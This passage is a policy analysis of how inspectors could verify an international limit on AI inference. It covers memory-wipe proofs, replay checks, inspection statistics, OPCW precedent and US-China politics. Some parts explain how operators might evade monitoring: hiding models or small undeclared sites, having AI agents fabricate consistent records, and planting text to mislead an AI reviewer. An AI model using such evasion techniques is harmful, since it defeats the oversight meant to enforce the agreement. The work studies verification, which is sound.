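The inspectors send a random starting number, and the machine fills its entire memory with numbers calculated from it. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at randomly chosen places and allow about a millisecond for each reply. A machine that stored the numbers can read them in that time, but one that kept a hidden model in its memory would have to recalculate the missing numbers, and each depends on so many others that there isn't time. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a design in which the processor can do about 40,900 steps in a millisecond, and recalculating one number takes at least 65,536.

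Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory. It then measured the speed on a server with H200 chips and estimated that a GB200 compute tray, one of the shelves in a rack, would take about 43 minutes. Disks are much slower. A 1-terabyte drive rated at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160, and Amodo estimates that a system with 15 terabytes of disks could take more than a day.

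A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3 percent of a site's working time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping every few minutes to stop hidden training, but wipes are currently far too slow for that. Less frequent wipes would probably be enough to enforce an inference limit if the racks had no disks and only slow outside links. After each wipe, the operator would reload the permitted model over a separate fast line from a store of files that the inspectors had checked. Any other model would have to come in through the 20-megabyte-a-second link, where a 2-terabyte file would take 28 hours, so a daily wipe would erase it before it finished loading. But a 15-gigabyte model would get through in less than 13 minutes, so this method would work only against the largest models.

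*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* also suggests proofs that account for more than 95 percent of a site's computing. Under an inference limit, though, the remaining 5 percent of a large site could still run tens of thousands of agents.

### Six layers and a trusted data center

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, divide verification into four tasks:

- confirming that models and their outputs came from the declared computation
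- confirming that the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require
- confirming that the operator has accounted for all the computing at known data centers
- confirming that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips

They then describe six sources of evidence, or layers.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records that the chips produce of their own work | The chips may be insecure, or their supplier untrustworthy |
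| Network taps | Data passing between chips, compared with the declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Physical measurements, combined with re-running some of the work | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
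| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully built, could verify an agreement by itself, and that several together would make up for one another's failures. For instance, a corrupted chip might sign a false statement, but it wouldn't change the reading on the power meter or stop an engineer from talking. The principle is sound, but they also expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The other three are available sooner, but nobody can say in advance how well they would work. The framework is meant for rules about thousands of chips running for months, so it doesn't cover model limits that a single rack could break.

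Replay checks also require a computer that has the model's weights and the users' text. An operator wouldn't send those to a rival government's computer, and the rival wouldn't trust a result from the operator's computer. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose installing verification hardware at each monitored data center to record evidence of what the AI chips do, and examining that evidence in a separate data center that both sides trust. A single shared facility would be easier to guard than hundreds of commercial ones, but each side would still have to make sure that the other hadn't tampered with any chip inside.

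In the design Cankaya describes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), the operator and the inspectors would each replay the same sample on a computer they trust, rather than on shared chips, and then compare the results. Strict controls on outgoing data would stop the inspectors' computer from leaking secrets. According to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, about 40 people at a Berkeley workshop mostly agreed on a similar basic design, in which operators declare their work and inspectors check it with devices added to existing data centers.

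*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* lists three ways to run the replay without either side trusting the other's hardware. The operator could run it inside an enclosure that the inspectors control, or the inspectors could run it inside one that the operator controls. The third way is a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the operator prove mathematically, without revealing the model or the text, that a declared model produced an answer.

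Zero-knowledge proofs, which researchers often dismiss as too slow, look less impractical if inspectors check only a sample of answers. One system took about 30 minutes to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take more than a month if each token needed its own pass. But a replay check can cover a whole answer in one pass. If the proofs worked the same way, 3,200 of them would take about 66 days on one machine, or a day on 66 machines. Frontier models are much larger, so proofs for them would take more time or more machines.

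### Are totals enough?

Cankaya argues that inspectors can't replace all this equipment with a few totals, such as the number of chip-hours a site spent on inference or the share of its computing that went to inference. Such totals are little help in detecting violations of more specific rules. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies each pass through a model, and random checks of that evidence afterward.

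Whether Cankaya is right depends on the type of limit. A volume limit restricts totals, so totals would provide most of the evidence. Under a model limit or a use limit, one site could comply while another with identical totals did not, so inspectors would need something like the records Cankaya describes.

In the online discussion of the draft of *A System Overview*, one critic objected that exact replay is impractical across a whole fleet of chips because every part of the system has to behave predictably at once, including the mathematical libraries, the links between chips and each company's own code. Any software update can break this. The critic expected the burden to fall on honest and dishonest work alike, and to drive serious work onto unmonitored chips.

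Cankaya replied that predictable results are already normal for inference, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4 models as an example. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the one before, so inspectors can't easily check one step at random. The published tests support Cankaya on inference. The difficulty with training matters for an inference limit mainly when an operator claims that it spent some of its hours on training.

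The critic's second objection, about false alarms, is harder to answer. To enforce a use limit, Cankaya would have AI agents read the sampled requests and look for forbidden work. If they read 10,000 requests a day at one site and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, they would raise 10 false alarms a day. A cheat wouldn't have to avoid the sample, because inspectors would soon get used to dismissing alarms. Cankaya's draft acknowledges part of the problem. Inspectors can't tell from a mismatch whether it was caused by cheating, a software bug or a stray particle that flipped a bit, and an agreement that treated every bug as a violation would quickly collapse. The draft says the parties would have to agree in advance on how to investigate, but it doesn't propose a procedure.

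Another participant proposed starting with a simpler method. Cloud companies already collect enough operating data to sort jobs roughly into training, inference and "potentially training," and a job in the last category would trigger an inspection. This could begin much sooner than exact replay. For an inference limit, the uncertain category would have to be "potentially inference," and it would be large because it would include reinforcement learning.

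### What has been tested

Most of the published tests cover one component at a time.

| Method | Tested on | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Replay that tolerates small differences | Three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights | Frontier models |
| Exact replay on ordinary processors | One model with 4 billion weights, on several Nvidia chips | Mixture-of-experts models, other makers' chips, training |
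| Fingerprinting traffic | One 400-gigabit link in a laboratory | The smallest packets, faster links, a whole data center |
| Memory proofs | A Raspberry Pi and one H200 server | A full rack, fast wiping of disks |
| Chip attestation | Commercial cloud services | Use between rival states |
| Limiting unexplained data in a site's output | Nothing; the researchers have sketched a prototype | Everything |
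| A data center that both sides trust | Nothing | Everything |

Researchers have started to combine verification tools. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing the development of automated AI research. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published afterward, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with the *DiFR* replay test on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers in a research cluster. There, a government-funded "red team" tries to defeat the system, has authority over the test plan, and publishes the results, including the failures.

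## How many inspections would be needed, and who would carry them out?

Recording equipment can show what a data center did, but an inspectorate still has to decide how many sites to check, find inspectors who understand them, and pay for the inspections. The number of visits needed depends mainly on how many sites are cheating and how often inspectors would detect it.

### The chance of catching a cheat

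Suppose an agreement covers 500 declared sites, 5 of them are breaking it, and inspectors visit 100 sites a year, picked at random. Assume for now that inspectors always notice a breach when they visit. The easiest method is to work out the chance that all five cheats escape. The first escapes if it is among the 400 sites that inspectors don't visit, which has a chance of 400/500. If it does, the other 499 sites include 399 unvisited ones, so the second escapes with a chance of 399/499, and so on:

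chance of catching at least one = 1 − (400/500 × 399/499 × 398/498 × 397/497 × 396/496) ≈ 1 − 0.33 = 0.67

Each fraction is close to 0.8, so 1 − 0.8⁵ gives almost the same answer. In general, if inspectors visit *n* of *N* sites and *m* sites are cheating, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵐ. If inspectors notice only a fraction *d* of the breaches at the sites they visit, the chance falls to about 1 − (1 − *d* × *n*/*N*)ᵐ.

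| Sites in breach (of 500) | Visits a year | Share of breaches noticed on site | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | All | 67% |
| 5 | 50 | All | 41% |
| 5 | 225 | All | 95% |
| 10 | 100 | All | 90% |
| 1 | 100 | All | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | Half | 41% |
| 5 | 100 | One in five | 18% |

If inspectors miss half the breaches at the sites they visit, the chance of detection falls as much as if they had made half as many visits. To bring it back to 95 percent, they would need about 450 visits, which is nearly every site.

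The 67 percent is a weaker deterrent if the five cheating sites belong to unconnected companies, because each company faces only a 20 percent chance of a visit. A government running all five sites has to worry about the 67 percent, because the exposure of any site would embarrass it. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a rational cheat goes ahead if the chance of being caught is less than gain ÷ (gain + penalty). At 20 percent, the penalty has to be at least four times the gain to deter a company. If inspectors miss half the breaches, the penalty has to be at least nine times the gain.

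### Hidden sites need far more visits

Random visits become much less efficient when inspectors are looking for undeclared sites among ordinary buildings. Parshall studied covert training in the United States by groups of 16 H100 chips, with each group drawing about 26 kilowatts including cooling. Electricity data would expose most groups that had their own meter, because few businesses use that much power around the clock. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged 50 kilowatts or more, only 6 had a load nearly as flat as an AI site's. Someone careful would therefore hide the chips behind the meter of a larger business, and about 235,000 American sites are big enough to hide a group this way.

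A covert training run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 such groups to finish within two years. Fewer than 3,000 random visits a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them in that time, assuming inspectors detected every group in the buildings they searched. About 6,700 visits a year would be needed if the cheat preferred much larger hosts. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

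These numbers look manageable because a cheater would have to spread a training run across many sites, but hidden inference could use as few as one. Ten groups of 16 H100-equivalents could run about 3,700 coding agents if the chips were GB300s, and finding at least one of the groups with 95 percent probability would take about 61,000 visits. Finding a single hidden group would take more than 220,000. Random visits are therefore a reasonable way to check declared data centers but an impractical way to find a few small undeclared ones. To find those, inspectors would have to rely on tips, chip records and power data.

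### What one day reveals

The 67 percent figure is based on the assumption that inspectors would notice any breach at a site they visited. This assumption is more realistic for a chemical plant, where traces and gaps in the accounts can remain after the work ends, than for a data center, where a finished workload leaves no residue.

If a cheating site runs forbidden work on 36 days a year, inspectors who arrive without warning and stay for one day have about a 10 percent chance of choosing a day when the work is running. This cuts the chance that 100 visits a year catch any of the five cheats among 500 sites from 67 percent to less than 10 percent. The visits would observe 100 of the 182,500 days that the 500 sites operate in a year. With the 48 hours' notice that a Schedule 2 chemical plant gets, the operator could stop the work before inspectors arrived.

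Continuous recording lets inspectors check the days when they are not on site. As with the replay checks described earlier, testing 3,200 randomly chosen records gives a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that falsified one in 1,000. An inspectorate could run that test on every declared site each year without sending anyone, which would raise each cheating operator's risk of being caught from 20 percent to 96 percent. By Cankaya's estimate, 500 such tests would keep about four server processors busy all year, or about 40 if they also had to reproduce the chips' rounding.

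The test works only if all the site's chips are connected to the recorder, and a person has to check that. Inspectors would visit mainly to count chips, inspect seals and look for rooms that don't appear on the plans. An occasional count may be enough under a volume limit, but continuous recording is justified when an operator could break the rule for a few hours and leave no trace, as is normally the case under a limit on models or uses.

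Arms control has used both remote monitoring and on-site inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that standing international organizations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, leaves cameras and seals at nuclear facilities and also conducts about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 sites. Scher and Thiergart think joint monitoring of data center entrances and cameras could be ready in less than two years, partly because fences and cameras are already there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates ordinary inspections as usable now, but adds that they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

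Monitoring equipment would also need maintenance. If the recorder at each of 500 sites needed one repair visit every two years, technicians would make 250 trips a year, more than the OPCW's yearly number of industry inspections. A broken recorder would look much like a sabotaged one, so inspectors would have to treat each failure as a possible violation.

### A hundred inspectors and late payments

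The OPCW is small for an organization that monitors the world's chemical industry. Member states appropriated €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. The OPCW's (2024) draft budget for 2025 had 471 staff posts, only 103 of them on inspection teams. The rest included people who process declarations, run the laboratory, translate documents, manage the money and guard the building. An AI inspectorate would need most of those jobs too, so counting only its inspectors would understate its size.

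Inspectors can normally serve no more than seven years, so the OPCW has to replace roughly 15 a year. Eleven new inspectors completed their initial training in the year to July 2025. The OPCW reported then that the limit makes it hard to keep the right mix of technical specialties and affects training and knowledge transfer. Member states have relaxed the rule. In November 2024 they let the Director-General rehire former inspectors, and in March 2025 the Executive Council allowed other posts to be opened to a second seven-year term as an exception. The OPCW says that rehiring has already made its work noticeably more effective.

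A strict limit on how long inspectors serve might do less harm to technical skill in AI, where knowledge goes out of date quickly. An inspector hired seven years ago would have started before ChatGPT existed. But inspectors would need years to learn how particular companies run their sites and where they might hide things, and those who had to leave would find the best-paid jobs at the companies subject to inspection. Banning such moves would protect secrets but discourage applicants.

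Money has been a more urgent problem for the OPCW. It finished 2022 with €6.9 million unspent, mostly because some states paid too late for the money to be used that year, and 32 states were in arrears in November 2025. The organization could absorb delays on that scale, but not a failure to pay by its largest contributor, the United States. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reproduces a September letter in which arms control experts put the unpaid American contribution at $17 million, about a fifth of the annual budget. The OPCW's financial advisers had already warned that it might have to cancel or postpone inspections, which they called an "unprecedented circumstance."

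By mid-October the United States had paid about 20 percent of its 2026 dues, according to Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026). Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, noted that the State Department itself had said that the OPCW and another agency facing funding limits advance American security. Later in October, Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reported that Washington had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The OPCW's reserve fund is meant to hold €8 million to €9 million, less than half of its shortfall by November, when the Director-General announced the pause in operations.

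A government can therefore weaken inspections everywhere by not paying for them. The risk would be greater under an AI agreement, because the United States and China would probably be the largest contributors and also host many of the sites inspectors most needed to see.

### Who would take the job?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior machine learning engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. On those rough figures, an engineer who became an inspector might take a pay cut of three-quarters or more. The OPCW faces much less competition from private employers when it hires chemists.

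Most inspection work doesn't need a frontier researcher. A data center technician can check serial numbers and seals, an accountant can compare contracts with chip records, and a software engineer can run a replay check. Expensive specialists would be needed to work out how fast a site's chips could run, design tests for new models and try to defeat the inspectorate's equipment. A hundred of them might be enough, although that number is a guess. Governments and companies could lend staff, but an engineer on loan from one AI company shouldn't inspect its competitors, and an inspectorate that depended on loans would lose its experts whenever a government or company called them back.

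### What might it cost?

The OPCW's 2025 budget, before one-off items, was €82.1 million, or about €410,000 for each of that year's 200 industry inspections. That figure overstates the cost of an inspection because the OPCW also does other work, such as overseeing the destruction of Syria's weapons, but it includes the headquarters, lawyers and laboratory that make inspections possible. The budget comes to about €174,000 for each of the OPCW's 471 posts.

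The estimates below apply those averages to an imaginary agreement with 500 declared data centers. The equipment cost and the specialists' pay are assumptions.

| Design | Assumptions | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Visits only | 100 visits at €410,000 | About €40 million |
| Visits and continuous recording | 225 visits at €410,000, €200,000 per site for equipment and upkeep, and 100 specialists at €600,000 | About €250 million |
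| Resident inspectors | 30 people at each site, at €174,000 | About €2.6 billion |

The resident design is modeled on a Cold War arrangement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that, under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This made sense for one factory on each side, but thirty inspectors at each of 500 data centers would mean 15,000 people, and they still couldn't see what the chips were computing.

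Visits alone would be cheap but would miss most short-lived violations, so the middle design is probably the minimum for a limit on models or uses. Its cost depends heavily on the number of sites. Estimates of how many data centers draw at least 10 megawatts range from 335 to 1,325. If five of 1,325 sites were cheating, inspectors would need about 600 visits for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and the total cost would rise to about €570 million.

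Even €250 million a year would be less than 2 percent of what Anthropic alone spends on computing, based on the $8.9 billion it spent in half a year. A yearly fee of €12.50 on each of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would raise the €250 million. Collecting the fee from chip owners would also make the inspectorate less dependent on any one government's contribution, if governments enforced payment.

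### Could AI do the checking?

AI could do much of the paperwork, such as comparing millions of serial numbers, matching rental contracts with declared hours and looking for companies that share a bank account. It could also write and test faster software for a given set of chips to help estimate how much work they could have done, which is an unsolved problem. The OPCW has started to study how AI could affect its operations.

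The clearest case for using AI in inspections is reading users' requests to enforce a use limit. If inspectors sampled 10,000 requests a day at each of 500 sites, they would have 5 million a day to read. At five minutes per request, that would take about 52,000 people working eight-hour days. At the speed Epoch AI estimates for a GB200 rack, one rack running a suitable model could read them all in about three and a half hours.

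At the earlier example's rate of one wrong flag in 1,000, the 500 sites would raise 5,000 false alarms a day, and 625 people would be needed to investigate them if each took an hour. At one in 100,000, six or seven people would be enough. The inspectorate could measure this rate by slipping requests known to be harmless into the sample. It could also slip in invented violations to estimate *d*, the share of real violations that the system catches, which the OPCW can hardly measure for its own visits.

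Agreeing on whose model to use would be harder, because the best ones come from companies that the agreement would cover. As with the replay computers, each side could run its own model on the same sample, and human inspectors could review any disagreements. Operators might also plant text in their records to mislead the model. Language models are known to be vulnerable to this, so the inspectorate would need to test for it.

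AI would also help cheats. Keeping a chemical plant's false records consistent takes time and involves people who might talk, but a team of AI agents could produce a consistent set for a data center overnight. Fingerprints taken at the time wouldn't expose records that were false from the start. Inspectors would still have to replay the work, measure the power and send someone to count the chips.

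## Would companies and governments let the inspectors in?

Inspectors can count chips and replay records only if both the company that owns the building and the government that controls the territory let them in. When diplomats negotiated the CWC, chemical companies were easier to persuade than the agencies that guard military secrets. The same may be true for AI, although AI companies would have more to lose than chemical companies did.

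### How the chemical industry came to support inspections

Some American chemical companies made poison gas in the First World War and then lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, the industry's attitude changed during the Vietnam War. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their image.

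In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, endorsed a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made them, so a ban would cost them no sales. They also expected better rules if they helped write them, and they knew that opposing the treaty would look bad.

In September 1989 about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, where diplomats talked to companies with about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. Industry experts then met the negotiators regularly in Geneva and helped to write the procedures for inspecting commercial plants. In 1991 Western trade associations proposed widening inspections to include random visits to any plant in the world that could make chemical weapons, because the plants that made listed chemicals were mostly in Western countries. The US government liked the idea at first, but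 pushed for a narrower rule after it realized that this one would expose some sensitive military sites.

Companies also had a trade reason to support the treaty, because the Convention restricts sales of listed chemicals to countries that have not joined. As the Senate debated whether to join, the association's president, Fred Webber, warned in a letter that American companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in exports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC* quotes the letter.

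Some of these motives would carry over to AI. Leading developers are already proposing joint limits, and they would rather help write the rules than have others write them. A treaty that cut non-members off from advanced chips would give companies at least as strong a reason to want their country to join. But the CWC didn't restrict anything chemical companies wanted to sell. A volume limit on inference would cap the AI industry's main product, so companies would have to accept lower sales as well as inspectors. A model limit that covered only a few dangerous systems would be much closer to the bargain chemical companies accepted.

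### Trial inspections

The industry also tested the inspections before agreeing to them. The association took part in seven trial inspections at chemical facilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. In one American trial, the plant installed a locked container for its confidential drawings so that inspectors could consult them on later visits without taking copies away.

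Another trial, at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, tested what companies feared most, that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. The team included a Monsanto engineer unfamiliar with the plant, whose job was to learn as many of its secrets as he could. In two and a half days, by looking around and reading records, he worked out enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money. He had no inspection duties and was supervised less closely than the rest of the team, so a real inspector would probably learn less.

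The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections would only slightly increase the risk of espionage, because a competitor could more easily bribe an employee than get a spy onto the right inspection team. Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency offered some reassurance, since no country or plant operator had ever complained that the agency had leaked trade secrets.

Governments could run similar trials at a few volunteer data centers long before they agreed on a limit. The most useful trial would have an engineer from a rival company try to steal confidential information.

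### What a plant may cover up

Under managed access, the host can hide things unrelated to the treaty if it proves its compliance in some other way. The Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets a state take whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect its secrets, provided it still demonstrates compliance. Inspectors may request only the information they need, and they may not record things they happen to see. They also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the OPCW.

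Suppose the hypothetical thiodiglycol company has a secret catalyst and an unusual reaction temperature that make its process cheaper. Before the inspectors arrive, staff tape over the temperature gauge, cover the labels on the catalyst drums and put a screen around a custom valve. They also turn off the monitors in the control room.

The inspectors still have to establish that the reactor isn't making mustard gas. The company could show them batch logs with the temperatures blacked out but the tonnages visible, and let them test a sample from the outlet pipe in blinded mode, which reveals only listed chemicals. If they suspect the screen hides an extra pipe, the company could let one inspector look behind it.

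The rules for challenge inspections work the same way. Article IX (*CWC Treaty Article 09*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) gives the suspected state both a right and a duty to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. Part X of the Verification Annex, on the same site, also allows random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings or rooms and the host keeps the others closed. A state with a hundred secret rooms would expose only a few, but it couldn't know in advance which ones.

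If a secret leaks anyway, the company has little chance of compensation from those responsible. The OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. Its Director-General can lift an inspector's immunity in serious cases, but a company would struggle to prove which inspector had leaked the secret. The United States therefore gave its companies a way to claim damages from their own government.

Hosts soon began to hide more than the convention's drafters had intended. Tucker (2001) reported in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that governments were restricting access to sites and records, and that inspectors had to let their hosts copy everything in their notebooks, laptops and cameras before they left. American officials drew the boundaries of plants so narrowly that inspectors couldn't verify the absence of banned chemicals. The inspected companies were generally willing to compromise, but the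 officials were not.

### The conditions the United States attached

The US Senate approved the Convention on April 24, 1997, five days before it took effect, by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed. To win over doubters, its supporters accepted 28 conditions, and Congress added further limits in the 1998 law that implemented the treaty. Opponents had argued, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* did, that the inspections were highly intrusive and still couldn't catch a determined cheater.

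One limit is that an owner can refuse to admit inspectors "for any reason or no reason" under Title 22 of the U.S. Code (*Foreign Relations and Intercourse*), and the government must then go to a judge. For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue a warrant if the government shows that the site is subject to inspection and that the OPCW chose it properly. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, which means evidence of a probable violation. That evidence may be hard to get if the accusing state wants to protect its sources. The warrant rule probably did the treaty the least harm, because the Convention itself allows for constitutional limits on searches.

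The law also bans sending samples abroad. Inspectors normally test samples on site, but in a disputed case the OPCW can send them to independent laboratories, as it did with the grenade and soil from Ukraine. It would have to test American samples in American laboratories, and other governments might not believe a result that cleared the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that the treaty's supporters worry this weakens confidence in the whole system.

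The most damaging provision lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The Convention does not permit such a refusal. In her 1998 article *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms control analyst Amy Smithson predicted that other countries would exploit the same loophole. By 2001, according to Tucker, India and Russia had taken steps to copy the American exemptions. He suggested that President George W. Bush promise not to use the power, so that the United States could demand an inspection in Iran without inviting Iran to refuse on the same grounds.

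The United States also did harm by declaring its chemical industry three years late, in May 2000, partly because agencies quarreled over which should be in charge. Inspectors couldn't visit American companies in the meantime, so European plants received most of the visits. In 1999 European governments refused to accept any more until the United States complied. Iran and other countries that were late with their own declarations used the American delay as an excuse.

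#### What the same law would do to AI inspections

American lawmakers drafting rules for AI inspections would probably start from the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and several of its provisions would cause trouble. The law keeps research data out of an inspection unless the Convention requires it. This is harmless in a chemical plant, but a limit on AI use would probably target research, so inspectors would be unable to examine what they had come to check. The law also bans sending samples out of the country. An equivalent ban on recorded computations would rule out a shared checking facility in a neutral country.

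When inspectors visit American chemical plants, an FBI agent accompanies them, but the law bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from coming along, presumably so that companies can admit inspectors without worrying about unrelated fines. A similar protection would be well worth including in a treaty on AI inference. Chinese data centers may contain smuggled American chips, and a check of serial numbers would identify them. Beijing would be much more likely to accept such a check if the treaty barred Washington from using the results to enforce its export controls.

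### What a data center would need to hide

Managed access works in a chemical plant because the secret and the evidence are usually in different places. The secret might be a temperature shown on a gauge, while the evidence is in the outlet pipe. In a data center they are often the same thing, because the model weights are both the company's most valuable secret and what an inspector needs to identify.

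| What the operator wants to hide | What inspectors could examine instead | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Whether a replay with the declared weights matches the recorded answers | Probably, if the operator trusts the computer that does the replay |
| Customers' questions and answers | Token counts and the name of the model | Yes for a volume or model limit, no for a use limit |
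| Methods that make models better or faster | Power use, and the speed of the best software the inspectors have | Only roughly |
| The identity of large tenants | Each tenant's total, under a code number | Yes, if a trusted office holds the names |
| Military and intelligence work | The number of chips | Only for a volume limit |

Model weights are easier to protect than they first appear because the files are so large. If inspectors could take out no more than 10 megabytes of notes per visit, they would need 200,000 visits to carry out a 2-terabyte model. Such a cap would also let hosts protect the weights without reading the inspectors' notes, a practice Tucker criticized.

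Small secrets are much harder to protect. An engineer could describe in one paragraph a new training method or a trick that doubles a chip's output, and would remember it without notes. The Monsanto engineer took away this kind of knowledge. Inspectors have a legitimate reason to ask about speed, because they need to know how much work a rack could have done. An operator could let them time its software on a test workload without showing them the code, but the operator might slow the software down for the test.

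The inspectors' five-year secrecy agreement may work better for AI than for chemistry. A chemical process can stay valuable for decades, but most AI methods would be out of date within five years. But a former inspector who leaked a method would have little to fear if nobody could prove where a rival had got it.

Customer data raises a different problem because the people who wrote the questions haven't agreed to inspection. A hospital might let inspectors count its tokens, but it would object if they read its patients' records. This would make a use limit the hardest of the three to get companies and the public to accept.

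### The assessors already inside

Some AI companies already let outsiders in. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the evaluation group METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

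OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

These arrangements show that a company can give outsiders deep access and still protect enough of its secrets to stay in business. They would not be enough for a treaty. The companies invited these particular groups, mainly to assess safety, and could presumably decline to renew the arrangements. None of the assessors works for a rival government. The assessors would also find it hard to prove a violation to the public, given how much evidence Anthropic cut from METR's October assessment.

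The CWC handles this tension better. A government can comment on an inspection report but can't delete anything from it, and the OPCW keeps most reports out of public view. If an AI inspectorate copied both rules, companies would have no need to redact and inspectors could rely on all their evidence, but the public would have to trust the inspectorate's summary.

American companies have also accepted some scrutiny from their own government. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, evaluate advanced models. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give agencies up to 30 days of access before release, for classified tests of hacking ability. Both arrangements are voluntary. Many people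 in the industry dislike the secrecy, and some fear that the tests will become a licensing system. Officials also reportedly told the Center to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the order into effect, so governments as well as companies can hold back an assessor's findings.

### The politics in Washington and Beijing

The US government's best reason to admit inspectors is that it would have to do so to get inspectors into China. American companies would be reluctant to obey a limit that Chinese companies could ignore, and intelligence agencies can't see inside Chinese data centers well enough to reassure them. Inspections could also help any administration defend the limit at home, because it could show critics evidence of compliance.

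The United States could object that, without a cap on visits to each country, most inspections would probably take place at American-owned sites, because American companies own most of the world's AI computing. A cap like the CWC's would even out the numbers but leave the larger fleet less thoroughly checked. American officials would also be wary of Chinese engineers on an inspection team, because they already accuse Chinese groups of hacking critical infrastructure and Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models. The CWC's right to reject individual inspectors would help with that, but it wouldn't persuade officials who, like President Trump, think the United States is far ahead and has no reason to accept limits.

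Beijing has the opposite incentive, since a limit on inference would restrain the country with more chips. It has also let international inspectors in before. China declared former chemical weapons factories after it joined the CWC, and Smithson reported that inspectors had visited and closed them within the first year. China's official AI safety framework also lists the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks.

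China has usually wanted consultation before inspections, as its position on challenge inspections shows, and unannounced visits to data centers would go against that. Washington would also learn from a full inventory how many advanced chips China has, which would help in designing export controls. Chinese negotiators might therefore accept taps and replay checks at a few declared sites more readily than a national chip count, while the Americans would want the count first.

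Neither the US nor China is ready to host inspectors yet. The Asia Society analysis found that the US agencies that understand advanced models lack the authority to make decisions about them, while those with authority lack the expertise. China has a similar problem, with many ministries involved and no clear body to evaluate risk. This could matter more than it seems, because a quarrel between agencies helped make the first American chemical declaration three years late. Each government could prepare by naming a national authority for AI before agreeing to any limit.

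### Military and intelligence work

Government secrets are the hardest to accommodate. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that American negotiators often talked about protecting trade secrets, but that shielding military and intelligence sites was a much greater problem in the CWC talks. The United States had already decided that it didn't need chemical weapons. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile in 1985, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised to give up any use of chemical weapons, including in retaliation, once the treaty took effect. The Pentagon was therefore protecting other secrets that inspectors might come across. With AI, armed forces and spy agencies want more of the very capability that the inspections would cover.

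Exempting military computing would be the easiest answer, but it would let a government keep inspectors away from chips by calling them military. At the GB300 benchmark rate, 200,000 H100-equivalents exempted this way could run about 4.6 million coding agents, and nothing would stop those agents from doing commercial research. A company that had reached its limit would also have a strong reason to look for a defense contract.

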